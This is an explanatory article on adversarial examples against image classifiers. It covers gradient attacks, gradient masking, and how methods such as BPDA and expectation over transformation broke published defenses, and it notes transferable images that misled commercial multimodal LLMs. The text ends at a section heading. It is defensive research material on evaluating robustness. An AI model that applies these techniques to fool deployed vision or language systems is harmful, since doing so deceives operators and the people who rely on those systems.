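# Why adaptive white-box attacks break defenses against adversarial examples, and what a robustness certificate must assume

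## Adversarial examples, attackers and what a robustness claim says

An adversarial example is an input to a machine-learning model that someone has altered slightly so that the model gets it wrong. Most research concerns image classifiers, programs that take a picture and return one label from a fixed list. The alteration is often too faint for a person to notice. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They printed photographs that the classifier AlexNet labeled correctly next to near-identical copies that it labeled "ostrich". Some of their altered images also fooled other networks, including ones trained on entirely different pictures.

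Researchers have since proposed many defenses. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues observed in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that later work had quickly shown that most of them were tested incorrectly or incompletely. Other researchers replace tests with certificates, which are proofs that no change within stated limits alters a model's answer.

Current systems are still vulnerable to adversarial examples. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) altered pictures using a standard attack on publicly available image models. The pictures also misled GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.2, whose weights the researchers did not have. In one test on 90 altered portraits of public figures, four widely used models failed to name the person pictured in 84% to 96% of cases.

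### Classifiers, loss and distance

A classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers. A color image of 32 by 32 pixels has three brightness values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers. Image files store each number as a whole number from 0 to 255, and papers usually rescale it to lie between 0 and 1. Many defense papers report results on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in this format, sorted into ten classes. Papers also often use MNIST, which holds gray-scale handwritten digits, and ImageNet, which holds larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

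A neural network turns the input $x$ into one score per class, called a logit and written $Z(x)_i$ for class $i$. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1, and the classifier's label $C(x)$ is the class with the highest logit. The network's weights are the numbers inside it that training adjusts.

The loss $L(x, y)$ measures how badly the output fits the correct label $y$. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability on the correct class. It is about 0.1 when that probability is 90% and about 4.6 when it is 1%. Training uses gradients to adjust the weights and reduce the loss. An attack also uses gradients, but to find changes to the input that increase the loss while the weights stay fixed. The attacker's gradient, $\nabla_x L$, has one entry per input number, which gives how fast the loss rises as that number increases. A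 single backward pass through the network computes all the entries.

"Slightly" needs a measure, and two are common. The ℓ∞ distance between two images is the largest change to any one number. The ℓ2 distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Adding 8/255 to all 3,072 numbers gives an ℓ∞ distance of 0.031 and an ℓ2 distance of 1.74, whereas switching a single number from 0 to 1 gives 1 on both measures. So an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 permits a faint change everywhere and forbids a strong change anywhere. (Some papers average the squared changes before taking the root, so ℓ2 figures from different papers are not always comparable.)

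Given a distance and a limit $\varepsilon$, the perturbation set $S(x)$ is the set of all images within $\varepsilon$ of $x$. An adversarial example is any $x'$ in $S(x)$ that the model misclassifies.

### Why small changes are enough

A change of 8 brightness levels out of 255 can change an image's predicted class because small effects add up across the image. A linear classifier with two classes, for example, multiplies each of the 3,072 numbers by a weight, adds up the results, and picks the first class if the total is positive. If every weight is +0.01 or −0.01, an attacker who may move each number by 8/255 can lower the ones with positive weights and raise the ones with negative weights. Each change lowers the score by about 0.0003, so all 3,072 together lower it by about 0.96. An image that scored 0.5 now scores about −0.46 and falls in the other class.

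Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) generalize this in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. With $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, the score can move by $\varepsilon m n$. The effect grows with the number of inputs, even though the ℓ∞ distance stays at $\varepsilon$.

Random noise of the same size does far less damage. If each number is shifted up or down at random, most of the shifts cancel, and the score in the example above typically moves by about 0.017, about 55 times less than under the attack. Szegedy and colleagues had already found this difference in real networks, which correctly classified about half of the MNIST digits under noise that made them almost unreadable to people, but none under adversarial changes about a sixteenth as large.

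Whether real networks fail *because* they are close to linear is less certain, though the arithmetic about dimension holds either way. The most common networks are piecewise linear, meaning they are made of flat pieces joined at bends. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) counts the pieces along straight lines leading away from an image and reports more bends in the attack's direction than in random directions. This contradicts the assumption that an image and its adversarial version share one flat piece. But in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) followed the target class's logit along the line from image to adversarial example and found that it changed almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9. The two results can both hold, since a line with many slight bends may still be nearly straight.

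### Three attacks

Goodfellow and colleagues turned the linear argument into an attack, the fast gradient sign method, which takes one step:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x, y))$$

The attack moves every input number up or down by the full $\varepsilon$, whichever raises the loss. For a linear classifier with two classes, this is the worst possible ℓ∞ change of that size. One such model had a 1.6% error rate at telling handwritten 3s from 7s, and the attack at $\varepsilon = 0.25$ raised it to 99%. For a deep network, the step is only a guess at the worst change, because the gradient approximates the loss well only near $x$, and the step may end far outside that region.

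Projected gradient descent, or PGD, repairs this by taking many small steps and computing a fresh gradient at each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack. It starts from a random point $x_0$ in the perturbation set and repeats

$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Proj}_{S(x)}\big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_t, y))\big)$$

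where $\alpha$ is the step size. The projection, Proj, brings the image back inside the set whenever a step has left it. For ℓ∞ this is simple clipping: any number now more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value goes back to the limit. (For ℓ2 the attacker steps along the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, and shrinks the total change if it has grown too long.) After some tens or hundreds of steps the attacker checks whether the label has changed, and if it has not, can start again from another random point.

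PGD looks for an adversarial example within a fixed distance. Carlini and Wagner asked how near the nearest one is. Their ℓ2 attack picks a wrong class $t$ and searches for the change $\delta$ that minimizes

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot f(x+\delta), \qquad f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Big)$$

The first term keeps the change small. The second is positive while some other class has a higher logit than $t$, so lowering it pushes the image toward class $t$. The constant $\kappa$ is normally zero, and raising it makes the attack aim for a more confident misclassification. The constant $c$ balances the two terms. If it is too small, the image never changes class, and if it is too large, the search overshoots the boundary and changes the image more than necessary. The attack therefore tries 20 values of $c$ by binary search, with up to 10,000 gradient steps for each.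 To keep every pixel value between 0 and 1, it writes the altered image as $\frac{1}{2}(\tanh(w)+1)$ and searches over $w$, which can take any value.

Carlini and Wagner compared seven choices of $f$, and the best did about three times as well as the worst. The worst was cross-entropy, which earlier papers had mostly used.

All three attacks follow gradients, so they can fail even when the model isn't robust, because the gradients may not point towards the adversarial examples that exist. Researchers call this gradient masking.

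### What the attacker wants, knows and may change

No classifier can withstand an attacker with unlimited power, such as one who can replace the whole image or rewrite the network's weights. A defense therefore needs a threat model, which states the attacker's goal, capability and knowledge. Carlini and colleagues point out that without one, nobody can test the designers' claims.

The attacker may want any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or a particular one (a targeted attack). Untargeted attacks are easier, but on ImageNet their success sometimes matters little for security, as when a classifier mistakes a German shepherd for a Doberman. In malware detection, the attacker wants a malicious program to be classified as harmless and has no use for the reverse.

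An attacker's capability is the set of allowed perturbations, which binds both the attacker and the defense's designers. If the designers claim robustness up to an ℓ2 distance of 1.5, an adversarial example that satisfies some ℓ∞ limit but lies beyond 1.5 in ℓ2 is useful to know about but does not refute their claim. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, argued against artificially limiting the attacker's computing time, because a model that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes one second.

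A white-box attacker knows the architecture, the weights and the defense. If the defense draws random numbers at run time, the attacker knows how it draws them but not their values. A black-box attacker lacks the weights and may only be able to send inputs and read the answers. This attacker can still, for example, run a white-box attack on a substitute model in the hope that the result also works on the target. Zhang and colleagues used this method to attack commercial systems. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) describes the white-box setting as the most common one for evaluation because it permits the strongest attacks.

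The custom of assuming a white-box attacker comes from cryptography, where Kerckhoffs's principle, from 1883, holds that a system should stay secure even when everyone knows how it works. Designs leak, and a defender cannot replace a whole design as easily as a password. The white-box assumption is also logically stronger, because a model that withstands every white-box attacker withstands every black-box attacker limited to the same perturbation set, while the reverse is false.

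The principle still allows some secrets. Carlini and colleagues ask that a secret be easy for the defender to replace and impossible for anyone to extract by querying the system. Random numbers drawn afresh for each input meet both conditions, but a fixed secret vector added to the network's output fails the second, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

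An evaluator can have full access to a defense without using that knowledge to design the attack. A static attack existed before the defense, and the evaluator runs it unchanged. An adaptive attack is designed after the defense is complete to exploit how it works, and only the threat model limits it. Running off-the-shelf PGD with full access to the weights is therefore both white-box and static, and a paper can truthfully report "white-box robustness" on that evidence alone. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, includes adaptive attacks in its definition of white-box attacks, which makes the distinction easy to miss. Designers tuned static attacks on earlier models. A new defense often changes the very property of the model that the attack relied on, so the attack may fail even though adversarial examples are as plentiful as before.

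### For every allowed change

A robustness claim about one input covers the whole perturbation set:

$$\text{for every } x' \in S(x): \quad C(x') = y$$

For a CIFAR-10 image and an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, most of the 3,072 numbers can take 17 different values, so the set can hold $17^{3072}$ images, a number nearly 3,800 digits long and far too many to check one by one. Random sampling helps little. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a system that fails one time in a billion, whereas an attacker searches for such failures deliberately.

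A single adversarial example therefore refutes the robustness claim for its input, while a failed attack shows only that one search, with one loss function and one number of steps, found nothing. Athalye and colleagues stress this asymmetry. A defense supported only by failed attacks is an empirical defense, and NIST describes many of the advances in protecting AI systems as empirical in this sense, adopted because they appear to work.

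The same reasoning applies to whole test sets. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a given attack. Mądry and colleagues measured it repeatedly for one CIFAR-10 network, which they had trained on PGD examples, with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255:

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| 7-step PGD, computed on an ordinarily trained copy (black-box) | 86.0% |
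| 7-step PGD, computed on a separately trained robust copy (black-box) | 64.2% |
| One-step attack (white-box) | 56.1% |
| 7-step PGD (white-box) | 50.0% |
| 20-step PGD (white-box) | 45.8% |

The network is the same in every row, and only the search improves. An evaluator who stopped at the one-step attack would have overstated the network's robustness by at least ten points. The last row is again only an upper limit, since a better attack could lower it further. Combining attacks can also lower it. If one attack fools images 1, 2 and 3 out of ten and another fools images 3, 4 and 5, each alone leaves 70% accuracy, but an attacker who tries both leaves 50%. Athalye and colleagues therefore recommend scoring each image by the best attack against it.

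Certificates approach the same unknown from below. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and for which someone has proved that no allowed change alters the label. Some of the remaining inputs may be perfectly safe, with a proof that nobody has managed to find. So, at any given limit $\varepsilon$,

$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; \text{true robust accuracy} \;\le\; \text{accuracy under attack}$$

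where the middle term is accuracy under the best attack that could exist.

For the linear classifier, the proven bound and the bound found by attack coincide. The classifier's score can move by at most $30.72\,\varepsilon$, so an image that scores 0.5 is provably safe up to about $\varepsilon = 4/255$. Slightly beyond that, the one-step attack succeeds, as long as no pixel is already at the end of its range. Deep networks have no such simple calculation, and proofs about them usually rely on approximations that understate their robustness. In 2019 Carlini and colleagues wrote that the estimated robustness of the best empirical defenses was often orders of magnitude greater than anyone could prove. Some of that gap was real but unproven robustness, and some may have been due to adversarial examples that no attack had yet found.

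## Defenses that hide the gradient

Many defenses have stopped attacks such as PGD through gradient masking, which makes the gradient useless but leaves the adversarial examples in place. The gradient may round to zero because the model's output saturates. The model may also include numerically unstable arithmetic or a step with no useful derivative, such as rounding. In a very long computation, the gradient may vanish or explode before it reaches the input.

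### Defensive distillation

Distillation began as a way to make networks smaller. A large network labels the training images with its probabilities, for instance 80% "seven" and 20% "one", and a smaller network learns from these soft labels. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, turned the method into a defense by keeping both networks the same size and adding a temperature $T$ to the softmax:

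$$F(x)_i = \frac{e^{Z(x)_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{Z(x)_j/T}}$$

A high temperature $T$ makes the probabilities more equal. The designers train a first network at, say, $T = 100$, record its probabilities for every training image, and train a second network at the same temperature, using those probabilities as labels. They set $T$ back to 1 when the second network classifies new images.

Papernot and colleagues tested defensive distillation with an attack that changes up to 112 pixels by a large amount. The attack reached its target class against ordinary networks in 95.89% of attempts on MNIST and 87.89% on CIFAR-10. Distillation at $T = 100$ cut these rates to 0.45% and 5.11%, and accuracy on unaltered images fell by less than 1.4 percentage points. Papernot and colleagues thought distillation had made the model smoother. The gradients seemed to support this, since their average size was below $10^{-40}$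 for 7,908 of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, compared with 8 images before distillation. Papernot and McDaniel (2016) then reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the defense also stopped the fast gradient sign method.

The tiny gradients come from the return to $T = 1$ at test time. During training the softmax divides every logit by 100, so the network learns to make its logits about 100 times larger, and at test time they are no longer divided. Carlini and Wagner found that the absolute values of the logits summed to 5.8 on average for an ordinary network and 482 for a distilled one.

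Suppose an ordinary network puts the correct class 5 points ahead of the runner-up. The runner-up's probability is then roughly $e^{-5}$, or 0.7%. With logits 100 times larger the lead is 500, and the probability is $e^{-500}$, about $10^{-217}$. The smallest positive number in 32-bit arithmetic is about $10^{-45}$, so the computer stores zero. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to logit $i$ is

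$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial Z_i} = F(x)_i - [i = y]$$

where the bracket is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. This is now $1 - 1 = 0$ for the correct class and $0 - 0 = 0$ for every other class. The backward pass multiplies these zeros by everything that comes before, the gradient at the input is zero, and the attack stays where it started. But multiplying all the logits by 100 does not change which one is highest. The scaling changes no label anywhere, so it cannot remove a single adversarial example.

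*Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) fixed the original attack with two small changes, dividing the logits by $T$ before the softmax and simplifying the rule for choosing pixels. The modified attack reached its target on 96.4% of MNIST images by changing about 36 pixels in each. It did slightly worse against a network without distillation, succeeding on 86% of images and changing 45 pixels in each. In their longer paper, Carlini and Wagner replaced cross-entropy with the difference between logits, which bypasses the softmax, and succeeded on every image. Distillation raised the average ℓ2 change they needed from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10.

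Working with logits isn't always enough, though. One version of the original attack already used them but failed because it gave as much weight to a very unlikely class's logit rising from −100 to −90 as to a change in the leading class's logit, and distillation magnified the error. The fast gradient sign method also kept failing even after the division by $T$, which Carlini and Wagner could not explain.

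The same saturation can arise by accident. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes attacks on classifiers for voting ballots. Some of these classifiers were so confident that they often output exactly 1 for one class and 0 for the other. Their gradients were zero, which the paper attributes to floating-point arithmetic. A modified loss again solved the problem.

### Nine defenses from one conference

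After distillation, evaluators made iterative attacks their standard test, and new defenses seemed to withstand them. Athalye and colleagues examined the defenses accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). They selected every paper that argued for white-box robustness without a proof, which excluded two papers with proofs and one that claimed only black-box security. They also included a paper on detecting adversarial examples, although it was not intended as a defense, for a total of nine. They attacked each one under the threat model stated in its paper.

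Seven of the nine defenses relied on what Athalye and colleagues call obfuscated gradients, which is gradient masking caused by the defense's design. (A network can also learn to mask its gradients during training.) Athalye and colleagues distinguish three kinds. Shattered gradients are nonexistent or wrong because the defense includes a non-differentiable or numerically unstable step. Stochastic gradients vary with random numbers drawn at run time. The third kind is vanishing or exploding gradients.

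| Defense | Gradient | Data | Limit | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | 0% |
| Input transformations, such as JPEG compression | Shattered, some also stochastic | ImageNet | 0.005 (ℓ2) | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality (detector) | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Stochastic | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | 0% |
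| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | ImageNet | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Vanishing or exploding | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Vanishing or exploding | MNIST | 0.005 (ℓ2) | 55% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | Usable | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | Usable | CIFAR-10 | 0.015 (ℓ∞) | 15% |

The ℓ2 limits in the table are averages per pixel. Some designers also combined their defense with adversarial training, in which a network learns from adversarial examples, but the table shows each defense alone. Athalye and colleagues count the first six as completely broken and Defense-GAN as partly broken. They could not refute the claims made for the last two, although the claims for cascade training were modest.

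Against random defenses they averaged the gradient over many random draws, a method called expectation over transformation. Shattered and vanishing gradients needed other tools.

### The backward-pass approximation

Many of these defenses put a preprocessor $g$ in front of an ordinary classifier $f$, so that the system computes $f(g(x))$. By the chain rule, the gradient an attacker needs is

$$\nabla_x L(f(g(x)), y) = J_g(x)^\top \, \nabla_u L(f(u), y)\Big|_{u = g(x)}$$

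where $J_g$ is the matrix of derivatives of $g$'s outputs with respect to its inputs. If $g$ rounds each pixel, its output is flat between jumps, so $J_g$ is zero almost everywhere and the whole product vanishes, however informative the classifier's own gradient may be.

The preprocessor must leave ordinary images nearly as they were, though, or the classifier would no longer recognize them. So $g(x) \approx x$, and the attacker can treat the derivative of $g$ as that of the function that returns its input unchanged, which is the identity matrix:

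$$\nabla_x L(f(g(x)), y) \approx \nabla_u L(f(u), y)\Big|_{u = g(x)}$$

Athalye and colleagues describe an attack called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the image through the real preprocessor, computes the classifier's gradient at the output, and applies that gradient to the original image.

Suppose the linear classifier with 3,072 weights of ±0.01 gives an image a score of 0.5, and we add a preprocessor that rounds each pixel value to the nearest multiple of 0.1. Values of 0.52 and 0.53 both become 0.5, so the gradient is zero and PGD does not move. BPDA uses the classifier's weights to find the direction that lowers the score, and shifts every value by the full 8/255, or 0.031, in that direction. A value of 0.52 that goes up reaches 0.551, which rounds to 0.6, while a value of 0.50 reaches only 0.531 and still rounds to 0.5. If the values are spread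 evenly, about 31% of them cross a rounding threshold, and each crossing shifts the classifier's input at that pixel by 0.1. The average shift is therefore 0.031, the same as without rounding. The score again drops by about 0.96, to roughly −0.46, so the rounding adds no robustness in this example.

BPDA also works on a layer in the middle of a network and with approximations other than the identity. The attacker needs a differentiable function that behaves roughly like that layer, and uses it only on the backward pass. Using the approximation on the forward pass as well made the attack on PixelDefend completely ineffective and the attack on thermometer encoding many times weaker, because it then targets a different model. The approximate gradients are slightly wrong, so BPDA often needs more steps than an ordinary attack.

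Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its designers hoped to break the near-linear behavior that Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed for adversarial examples. Their own attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 50%. Athalye and colleagues reduced it to 1%, with half the maximum perturbation, by replacing each jump in the encoding with a ramp on the backward pass. With adversarial training added, the designers reported 80% accuracy, but the new attack reduced it to 30%, below the 47% that adversarial training had achieved without the encoding. The model had been trained against the designers' weaker attack, which left it vulnerable to the stronger one.

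A gradient can also be wrong even when every step has a derivative. The detector in the table uses an image's distances to its nearest neighbors. Its gradient describes only the current neighbors, which change as the image moves, so following it doesn't help the attacker. Numerical instability can also make gradients unreliable. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-examined thirteen later defenses in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* and found one that applied $\log(\exp(y))$ to its output. Mathematically this equals $y$, but in 32-bit arithmetic the exponential overflows once $y$ passes about 88, and the step made the gradients unstable. Once they removed it, their attack broke the defense.

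### Long computations and reparameterization

PixelDefend and Defense-GAN replace the input with a similar image that a generative model, which is trained to produce realistic images, could have made. Finding that image takes a long loop of small steps. An attacker who differentiates through the loop has to multiply together one matrix of derivatives for each step. Over 200 steps, scaling the gradient by 0.9 per step shrinks it to less than a billionth of its original size, while scaling it by 1.1 per step makes it about 190 million times larger.

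Reparameterization removes the loop from the calculation. The attacker writes the input as $x = h(z)$, where $h$ is a differentiable function whose outputs the preprocessor $g$ does not change, so that $g(h(z)) = h(z)$. Then $f(g(h(z))) = f(h(z))$, and the attacker can search over $z$ without differentiating through $g$.

Defense-GAN contains a suitable $h$. Its generator $G$ turns a list of random numbers $z$ into a picture of a digit, and the defense looks for the $z$ whose picture lies closest to the input and classifies that picture. An image that $G$ itself produced should pass through untouched. Athalye and colleagues therefore minimized

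$$\|G(z) - x\|_2^2 + c \cdot \ell(G(z))$$

where $\ell$ is a loss that falls as the classifier moves toward a wrong answer. The search found an adversarial example for every image in under a minute each, with changes about 1.46 times as large as an undefended classifier needed.

These images reduce a perfect version of Defense-GAN to 0% accuracy. The actual loop is imperfect and alters even the generator's own images, so the attack failed against it. Athalye and colleagues then used BPDA instead, which left 55% accuracy. Part of that remaining accuracy therefore comes from the loop's errors. Against PixelDefend, BPDA alone cut accuracy from the claimed 46% to 9%.

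### Warning signs

A masked gradient often shows up in a defense's own published results. Athalye and colleagues list five signs:

- A one-step attack does better than an iterative one. The iterative attack has more chances to improve, so it has probably become stuck.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box one. Images made on another model cut thermometer encoding with adversarial training to 67%, while the designers' white-box attack left 80%.
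- An attack with no distance limit fails on some images. It may replace the whole picture, so it should always succeed, yet the Defense-GAN designers' attack fooled even their weakest model only 30% of the time.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none.
- A larger distance limit does not make the attack more successful.

Gradient masking does not always produce these signs. A model may also mask its gradients only partly, so *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) treats masking as a matter of degree and proposes several metrics for it.

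*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) examines a defense that had looked unusually convincing. The defense combines predictions from several layers of a network and several noisy resolutions of the image. When its designers ran an attack with no distance limit, the attack produced a recognizable picture of the target class, which suggested that the gradients worked. But plots of the loss close to an image showed large spikes and many places where a gradient-based attack could get stuck. The evaluators also rebuilt the network's last layer so that every test image was guaranteed to have an adversarial example nearby. The original attack found only 60% of them, so it was too weak to support any claim of robustness.

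Much of the masking came from the rule for combining the layers' predictions, which sorts the adjusted scores for each class and takes the third highest. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues attacked a copy that used a plain average instead, then tried the resulting images on the real model. They also averaged over the random noise, took more steps and used a different loss. Together, these changes reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 62% to 11%.

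### k-Winners-Take-All

Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, masked gradients on purpose. They asked whether a network's adversarial examples could be "evasive rather than eliminated", and they knew that BPDA had broken earlier attempts. Their defense changes the activation function, which most networks apply after each layer and which usually just sets negative values to zero. The new function keeps the $k$ largest values in the whole layer:

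$$\phi_k(y)_j = \begin{cases} y_j & \text{if } y_j \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest elements of } y \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If one value lies just above the cut-off and another just below it, a tiny change to the image can swap them. The next layer then loses one input entirely and gains another, so its output jumps, which changes the winners in later layers. Xiao and colleagues proved that in wide layers even small changes to the input are very likely to cause such a swap. Jumps are much rarer when the weights change and the image stays fixed, so the network can still train. They also argued that BPDA would fail because they knew of no smooth approximation to the function, and the errors of any approximation would accumulate from layer to layer.

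On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation limit of 8/255, they reported 13.1% accuracy under attack for an ordinarily trained network and 50.0% for an adversarially trained one. Tramèr and colleagues plotted the loss along a random direction and found that it jumped several times before any pixel had changed by 0.1% of its range. Each gradient was correct between jumps but couldn't predict the loss beyond the next jump, so PGD with 400 iterations found adversarial examples only by chance.

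To estimate the general slope of the loss, Tramèr and colleagues added random noise to the image, with a standard deviation of 8/255, and averaged the gradient over 20,000 noisy copies before each step. This required no smooth approximation of the activation function. After 100 steps, accuracy was 0% for the ordinary network and 0.16% for the adversarially trained one.

The original tests used 20 to 40 iterations without restarts. For a black-box test, Xiao and colleagues used images made on an independently trained copy, an approach that *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) calls weak and not adaptive. Such images work well only when the copy is very similar to the target, and separately trained networks can differ greatly in their internals. Tramèr and colleagues point out that attacks using only the model's final label can do as well as gradient attacks if they run long enough.

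### SABRE

SABRE is a preprocessor that filters noise out of the input, which the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading security conference, accepted in 2024. Its designers reported that it cut the success rate of the best attacks on CIFAR-10 from 29% to 11%. In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, Carlini (2024) found results in the paper that no correct test could produce. One was an accuracy of about 93% at an ℓ∞ limit of 0.5, a limit large enough for an attacker to turn every image the same solid gray. On speech recordings, the model was more accurate under attack (about 96%) than without one (84%).

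The cause was a misuse of BPDA. The designers' test code replaced the preprocessor's gradient with that of the identity function, as an attacker would for a step that has no derivative. But SABRE was already differentiable, so this replaced a good gradient with a worse one. Carlini removed the replacement by changing one line. Accuracy fell to 0% on CIFAR-10, and also on MNIST once he raised the number of iterations from 7 to 100.

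The designers then released three more versions, and Carlini broke each with another small change:

- The second version rounded the pixels, using a function meant to have a usable slope. By mistake the function subtracted a small multiple of the input from the rounded value, so its slope was negative almost everywhere and pointed away from the adversarial examples. Carlini wrapped it in BPDA, this time with good reason, and the attack succeeded on every CIFAR-10 image.
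- The third version rounded values to a few levels with no slope at all and appeared to keep 90% accuracy. Carlini switched off the rounding while he searched, switched it back on to test the images, and got 0%.
- The fourth version had no rounding, but PGD raised its accuracy to 100%. Carlini reversed the direction of the steps and accuracy fell to 4%. He did not establish why the gradients pointed backwards.

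On MNIST, the second version of the defense rounded every pixel to black or white, and the attack succeeded on only 21% of images. Most MNIST pixels are already close to 0 or 1, and a change of 0.3 cannot move a pixel from 0 past the threshold at 0.5. This robustness is real, but it comes from the rounding, not from SABRE. An earlier paper had reported an even lower success rate, 13%, against rounding alone. When Carlini rounded to steps of 0.1 instead, the attack again succeeded on every image.

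### When masking slows an attacker

SABRE's designers conceded that the argument about gray images was theoretically sound, but replied that it "does not guarantee that any attack method would find such perturbations". Xiao and colleagues had relied on a similar assumption, that the existence of adversarial examples may not matter if attackers cannot find them.

Masking does stop some attackers. Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, placed a small denoising network in front of an ordinary classifier and trained only this front end, for one pass through the data at most. Every part was differentiable, and the front end even had a shortcut connection of the kind that normally helps gradients flow. They also tested groups of three classifiers that answered each query with one member picked at random. The table gives accuracy on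 CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8/255:

| Model | PGD | Random search using only the outputs | BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier | 0% | 1% | not run |
| One classifier with front end | 88% | 1% | 0% |
| Three classifiers, picked at random | 2% | 76% | not run |
| Three classifiers with front ends, picked at random | 89% | 74% | 3% |

The front end blocks PGD, and the random choice blocks the search that uses only outputs, so attackers who run standard tools or can only send queries make little progress. But because the front end hardly changes the image, an attacker who knows the design can skip it and almost always succeed. This attack used 10 steps per attempt, while the failed PGD attack used 50.

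The extra work can also be substantial, especially for anyone who wants to alter many images. An attack on k-Winners-Take-All that makes 100 moves and computes 20,000 gradients for each one needs two million gradients per image. But a slower search does not make the model more robust. Designers also can't count on the delay, because once someone has found a way around the masking, others can reuse it on every image. Carlini broke the third version of SABRE on the day its designers finished releasing it.

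## Defenses that rely on randomness or on cleaning the input

A randomized defense changes the image or the network differently each time it runs. Athalye and colleagues broke the ones they examined in 2018, but designers kept using randomness. Since 2022, they have often combined it with diffusion models, the technology behind many image generators, which clean the image before an ordinary classifier processes it. The gradients of such a system are random and take a lot of computation. DiffPure is the best-known example, and published estimates of its accuracy under attack range from 81% to about 17%.

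### Averaging over random draws

One defense from the 2018 study enlarges a 299-by-299 image to a random size of up to 330 by 330, then pads it to 331 by 331 with the image at a random position. This can produce 12,528 patterns of resizing and padding. An attacker can use the gradient for one pattern to fool the classifier under that pattern, but the defense will probably draw another when it classifies the adversarial image.

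The attacker therefore needs to raise the average loss over all the transformations $t$ that the defense may draw from its distribution $T$. This average is a weighted sum, and the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[L(f(t(x)), y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[\nabla_x L(f(t(x)), y)\big] \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \nabla_x L(f(t_i(x)), y)$$

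At every step, the attacker estimates the average gradient from $k$ fresh draws, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT). For continuous noise, the sum becomes an integral, and the equation still holds if the loss is reasonably smooth. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) introduced EOT for a different purpose, to make adversarial examples that still work when the angle or viewpoint changes.

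"Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization", which introduced the random resizing defense, reported 32.8% accuracy against an attack on a small, fixed set of patterns. It dismissed a larger attack as "computationally impossible". But the attacker doesn't need to compute the gradients for all 12,528 patterns, because a fresh sample at each step estimates their average without overfitting to any fixed set. Athalye and colleagues used this method, called expectation over transformation (EOT), to reduce accuracy to 0%, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the defense misclassified the image ten times out of ten.

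The number of draws an attacker needs depends on how much the gradient varies, and the error of the estimate shrinks only with the square root of $k$. If a defense adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to each entry of the gradient of the earlier linear classifier, which has 3,072 weights of ±0.01, a single draw gives the right sign for only 58% of the entries. A full step of 8/255 based on those signs lowers a score of 0.5 to about 0.35, so the label stays the same. Averaging 20 draws gives the right sign for 81% of the entries and lowers the score to −0.11. With 100 draws, the score falls to −0.42, close to the −0.46 that the exact gradient achieves.

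An iterative attack draws new random values at every step, so taking many small steps also averages out some of the noise. The original evaluation of stochastic activation pruning, which sets random values inside the network to zero, used only a single-step attack. Athalye and colleagues first fixed a division by near-zero numbers that had made the gradients explode. They then attacked with many steps, using ten random draws at each, and reduced the defense's accuracy to 0%.

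An attack with 200 steps and 20 random draws per step needs 4,000 gradients for each image. If the defense also runs a denoising network 100 times per image, the attack needs 400,000 forward passes and 400,000 backward passes through that network. Evaluations of such defenses therefore often use only 512 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, which gives each result a standard error of about two percentage points.

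### Ensemble Everything Everywhere, one change at a time

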